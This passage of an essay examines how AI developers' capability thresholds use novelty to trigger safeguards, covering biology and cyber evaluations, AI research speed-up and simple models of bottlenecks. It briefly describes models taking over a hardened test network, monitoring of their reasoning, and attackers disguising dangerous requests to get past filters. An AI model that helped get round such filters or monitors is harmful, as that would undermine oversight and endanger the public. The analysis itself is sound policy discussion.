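| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% |
| Roles and a timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT roles | 18% |
| A yes-or-no statement that AI was used | 0% |

The gap between 18% and 68% suggests that roles designed for human authors leave out much of what matters about AI assistance. Adding a timeline to the roles helped by only four points, while the rest of the ledger added 22. In 45 recorded sessions, the ledger captured an average of 6.7 distinct roles, while CRediT captured 4.7. Logging each event took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the ledger is fast enough to use.

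The benchmark measures whether a ledger preserves information that passed through it, so it can't show how often real projects depend on information that bypassed the ledger. A third study found that the ledger greatly improved reviewers' impressions of fairness, with a smaller gain in trust, but it used four language models to simulate the reviewers. Human reviewers might react differently, especially if they had to read the ledger themselves.

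A ledger at Anthropic or OpenAI could have shown what people typed and which results they selected, but not what they said in person. The scientists on the other side could have protected their claims with less effort by publishing a draft's cryptographic fingerprint and keeping the draft private. If they later released the draft, anyone could check it against the fingerprint, which would prove that the draft existed by the date the fingerprint was published. This would have settled what Mestre or Buckmaster had written before the company's announcement. It would not have shown whether anyone at the company knew of it.

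## How capability thresholds use the distinction

The scientists in the disputes over ART and the fluid equations were mainly arguing about credit. AI developers face a similar question when they decide how tightly to guard a model, because they have to judge whether it helps people reach known dangers or could help them create new ones. Several developers publish frameworks that list capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, and some thresholds refer explicitly to novelty.

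### What the frameworks say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability could open a new kind of route to such harm, one with "no ready precedent". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

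| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Put misuse safeguards in place before release, with strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat with no human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
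| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Filter requests, control access, test for ways around the filters and secure the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Apply at least the same protections to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |

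Novelty is only one way to reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology. A model also qualifies if it can use laboratory equipment to make an already known, regulated threat from start to finish. OpenAI tracks only "net new" risks, meaning outcomes that nobody could have achieved with the tools of about 2021 at the same scale or cost, or with the same people. An old poison could meet that condition if AI let amateurs make it for the first time.

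A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist on a team developing a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. The model would have to fill that role all the way from design to release. The weapon has to be new, but the model could meet the definition without contributing anything new, by recalling specialist knowledge that few people have.

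ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 previously concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic changed the wording in May 2026 and called the change a clarification, although its version history lists it as a revision. Replacing a world-leading specialist seems harder than helping a team that already has experts, so the new wording probably makes the threshold harder to meet.

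Anthropic recommends that safeguards at CB-2 be strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, but it presents this as a goal for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises to keep at least the protections it already uses for known weapons, whatever its competitors do. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would therefore be committed to applying safeguards to more uses, but not necessarily to making those safeguards stricter.

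Other frameworks don't use the distinction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk in terms of lower barriers for attackers and greater impact, and the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI uses very similar language. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, has one misuse threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold is based on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm, so a model could cross it with either old or new methods.

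### The biology judgements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's judgements on earlier models were also close. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for any earlier model, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter. In September, it said it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

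In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, an exercise that gave 32 participants 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Twenty-seven participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

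Other results suggested that the model could not replace a specialist. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best overall score went to a team of phage experts. Anthropic found that the model was very good at literature review and computation but often misjudged which technical details mattered. It also overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This weakness is relevant to CB-2 because a team developing a new weapon would have to decide which ideas were worth months of laboratory work.

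The numbers are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's earlier crop-protection exercise, graders estimated that work done with the older Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 days without AI. Such estimates depend heavily on the task, so an estimate of 15 days can mean different things for different tasks. The low feasibility scores may also reflect the time limit, because a real weapons programme could spend months improving a plan. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

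He agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' usual failures. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

A simple calculation shows how a sudden step could follow a small improvement in test scores. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. A model has a 90% chance of success on four of them and 2% on the fifth, so the chance of finishing is

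0.9⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 1.3%.

If the success rate on the fifth step rises to 90%, the chance of finishing all five steps becomes 59%, 45 times what it was, but the average score across the steps rises only from 72% to 90%. A better harness could also produce this improvement after the developer has finished testing the model.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. In the example, evaluators would track the fifth step separately and see that it was the only remaining obstacle. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or its tools changed, which is expensive when each test requires a new group of experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the Mythos 5.1 decision, criticises the dependence on human-run tests. The newest automated CB-2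 test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic adds safeguards even to models that have not crossed CB-2. It launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5.

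This makes a wrong decision about CB-2 less dangerous for the public models. Such a mistake matters more for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical and security organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber security

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber security. The UK's AI Security Institute has since said that its tests on a hardened network support OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

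A model meets the Critical definition if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

Only the second criterion for the Critical level explicitly requires a new strategy. The first requires finding flaws that the software's makers don't know about, but these could all be variants of familiar types. A model that searched thoroughly enough with standard methods could therefore be Critical without inventing a new kind of attack. The High level also concerns scale. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

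The institute's result fits part of the second route, because the models received only a goal and took over a hardened network. Whether their strategies were historically new is still unknown, and success on one simulated network can't show what they could do to many real systems. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard avoids some of this difficulty by letting the company add safeguards before anyone has proved that an attack is new.

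The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It also isolated the test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

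### How much AI speeds up AI research

The thresholds for AI research are based on speed and on replacing researchers, and do not mention new ideas. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automated research. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one year, which Anthropic distinguishes from doubling each researcher's productivity.

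OpenAI has published data on how well its agents do research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, says the company has built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined how the agents' performance varies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

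| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI maintains people are still central to AI development. The figures show rapid improvement on already defined tasks, but they don't measure how often an agent chose a good research question.

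In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true if AI is replacing other sources of progress that have weakened, since it could then be a major factor without making overall progress faster.

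The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

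An estimate this close to two makes it hard to tell whether a threshold of two has been crossed. Anthropic said in September that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Mowshowitz objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 remained below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

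### Why routine speed-up has a limit

Agents can do routine work much faster without speeding up a whole project by the same amount. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent on routine work. If AI does the routine work ten times faster, that work takes 8 days and the other 20 days stay the same. The project then takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. Even if the routine work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed five.

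| Share of work sped up | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. It also gives a rough way to interpret OpenAI's figures. Suppose a project consists only of equal-sized two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents finish 46% of them instantly but give no help with the rest. The project then goes at most 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because agents may help with tasks they can't finish, or smaller, because people have to check the agents' work.

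The formula treats the amount and kind of work as fixed, but faster experiments can change how people do research. A team that can run a thousand experiments in a day may no longer need the insight to choose which ten to run. Search would then replace some of the slow thinking, and the 20 days in the example would shrink too.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to the work that people still do when they direct AI agents. The model divides a task into *E* small decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, which means that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the work into manageable pieces. Their total effort is

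H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × *E*,

where the three other terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing the work.

If these four terms add up to 0.15, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 150 units of human effort and one with 2,000 takes 300. A better agent lowers the 0.15, but human effort still doubles when the task doubles. Human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms fall to zero. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 without changing this pattern. The simulations illustrate the model but don't test it, because they use the model's assumptions.

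Liang lists five assumptions and what would happen if each one failed:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One broad instruction can settle many of them, so effort may grow more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The boundary is less sharp, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
| People must inspect the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs can make checking almost free |
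| People already know what they want | Exploratory work needs more human involvement, while an agent with its own goals would need no instructions |
| The agent does not learn during the task | Effort could grow much more slowly, because the agent would need less and less guidance |

Liang thinks learning during a task is the most likely reason the framework would fail. Two of the other assumptions are already doubtful in mathematics. A one-sentence instruction to prove or disprove a conjecture can lead to a proof with hundreds of steps, and a program such as Lean can check them all.

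Liang also defines novelty differently from historians of ideas. A user's unusual taste in chart colours is novel in this sense if the agent can't guess it, although it adds nothing to human knowledge. A new theorem needs no novel decisions if the agent can find and prove it without further guidance. The fraction ν therefore measures how much guidance the agent needs, and can't show whether the agent can produce ideas that no one has recorded.

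Liang concludes that AI will greatly increase people's ability to exploit existing knowledge but will not speed up exploration at the frontier. If so, AI would help with known threats well before it helped with new ones. But Liang's model assumes that novel decisions need people, so it can't be evidence that they do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a hard limit in the near future, though METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where Liang would also expect AI to do best.

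### Arguments for using novelty as a criterion

Defences usually depend on knowing the threat. Doctors can stockpile vaccines for known diseases, and DNA synthesis companies can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. A new disease might have no vaccine and match nothing on the lists. OpenAI gives this reason for its Critical level in biology, which concerns threats that could kill millions of people and against which society has few safeguards.

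A model's own safeguards have the same weakness. Developers train filters on examples of dangerous requests, so a filter may catch questions about a well-known toxin and miss a request for an unfamiliar one with the same effect. This is a good reason for Anthropic to guard a wider range of uses at CB-2.

The distinction can also help legitimate researchers, who would lose many useful biology tools if developers applied their broadest restrictions to every model that helps with known methods. Fable 5 launched with restrictions roughly that broad, and Anthropic reduced them within two months. A separate threshold for new weapons lets a developer allow some questions until it has evidence of that greater danger.

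### Arguments against it

Known methods can already do enormous harm. CB-1 covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the weaknesses behind this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks were not new.

Spreading a known method widely can also be more dangerous than giving a few people a new one. To use invented numbers, suppose a known weapon could kill 1,000 people, and a model increases the number of groups able to make it from 10 to 500. If each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year, expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 500. If the model instead lets one group make a new weapon that could kill 100,000, that adds 100 expected deaths a year at the same odds. A new weapon that could kill 10 million would add 10,000, so novelty can matter more when it brings much greater severity. But the calculation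 depends on severity and the number of users, and a threshold could measure both directly.

It may also take a long time to learn whether an idea is new. The count of apparently new Erdős solutions from Aletheia kept falling as people found earlier sources. Those sources were public, but governments have classified much of the record on weapons, so evaluators may never be able to complete the same search. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, and that its danger thresholds are less well defined. An evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network, but nobody can safely build a new pathogen to test a model's design.

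These objections are strong reasons not to make novelty a condition for the strictest safeguards, but there is still a case for preparing separately for new threats. OpenAI's Critical definitions partly avoid the problem because a model can also qualify through autonomy or, in cyber security, by finding enough unknown flaws. CB-2 has no such alternative, so a model would stay at CB-1 however many amateurs it could help to make a known weapon.

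### How one result can be misjudged in two ways

In the earlier hypothetical hotel lock example, a model opens a well-protected lock during a safety test by listening to its motor. The developer's rules, also hypothetical, require ordinary misuse filters for a model that uses known attacks and a halt to development for one that devises new attacks.

Suppose a locksmiths' newsletter described the method in 1994, but the evaluators don't find the newsletter. They call the attack new and halt development of the model. Security teams that would have used it to check their own locks have to wait. Lock makers pay for research into a defence, although the newsletter had already explained that a noisier motor would solve the problem.

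Now suppose nobody had thought of the attack before. The evaluators find one paper on recording motors and another on working out typed text from the sound of the keys. They decide the model merely combined the two, and the developer releases the model with filters that look for questions about factory codes and lock picks. A thief who asks for help analysing an audio recording gets past the filters, and no hotel has a defence ready.

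Evaluators can mistake an old attack for a new one or a new attack for an old one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose they judge 90 old attacks and 10 new ones. If they fail to find the source of 30% of the old attacks and wrongly dismiss 20% of the new ones, they would label 27 old attacks and 8 new ones as new, and miss 2 new ones. If they required stronger evidence before calling an attack new, they would mislabel fewer old attacks but probably miss more than 2 new ones.

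Both old and new attacks can open a hotel lock. If the rules also required a halt for any model that could open most hotel locks without help, evaluators could test the model on a few hundred locks without first deciding whether its method was new.
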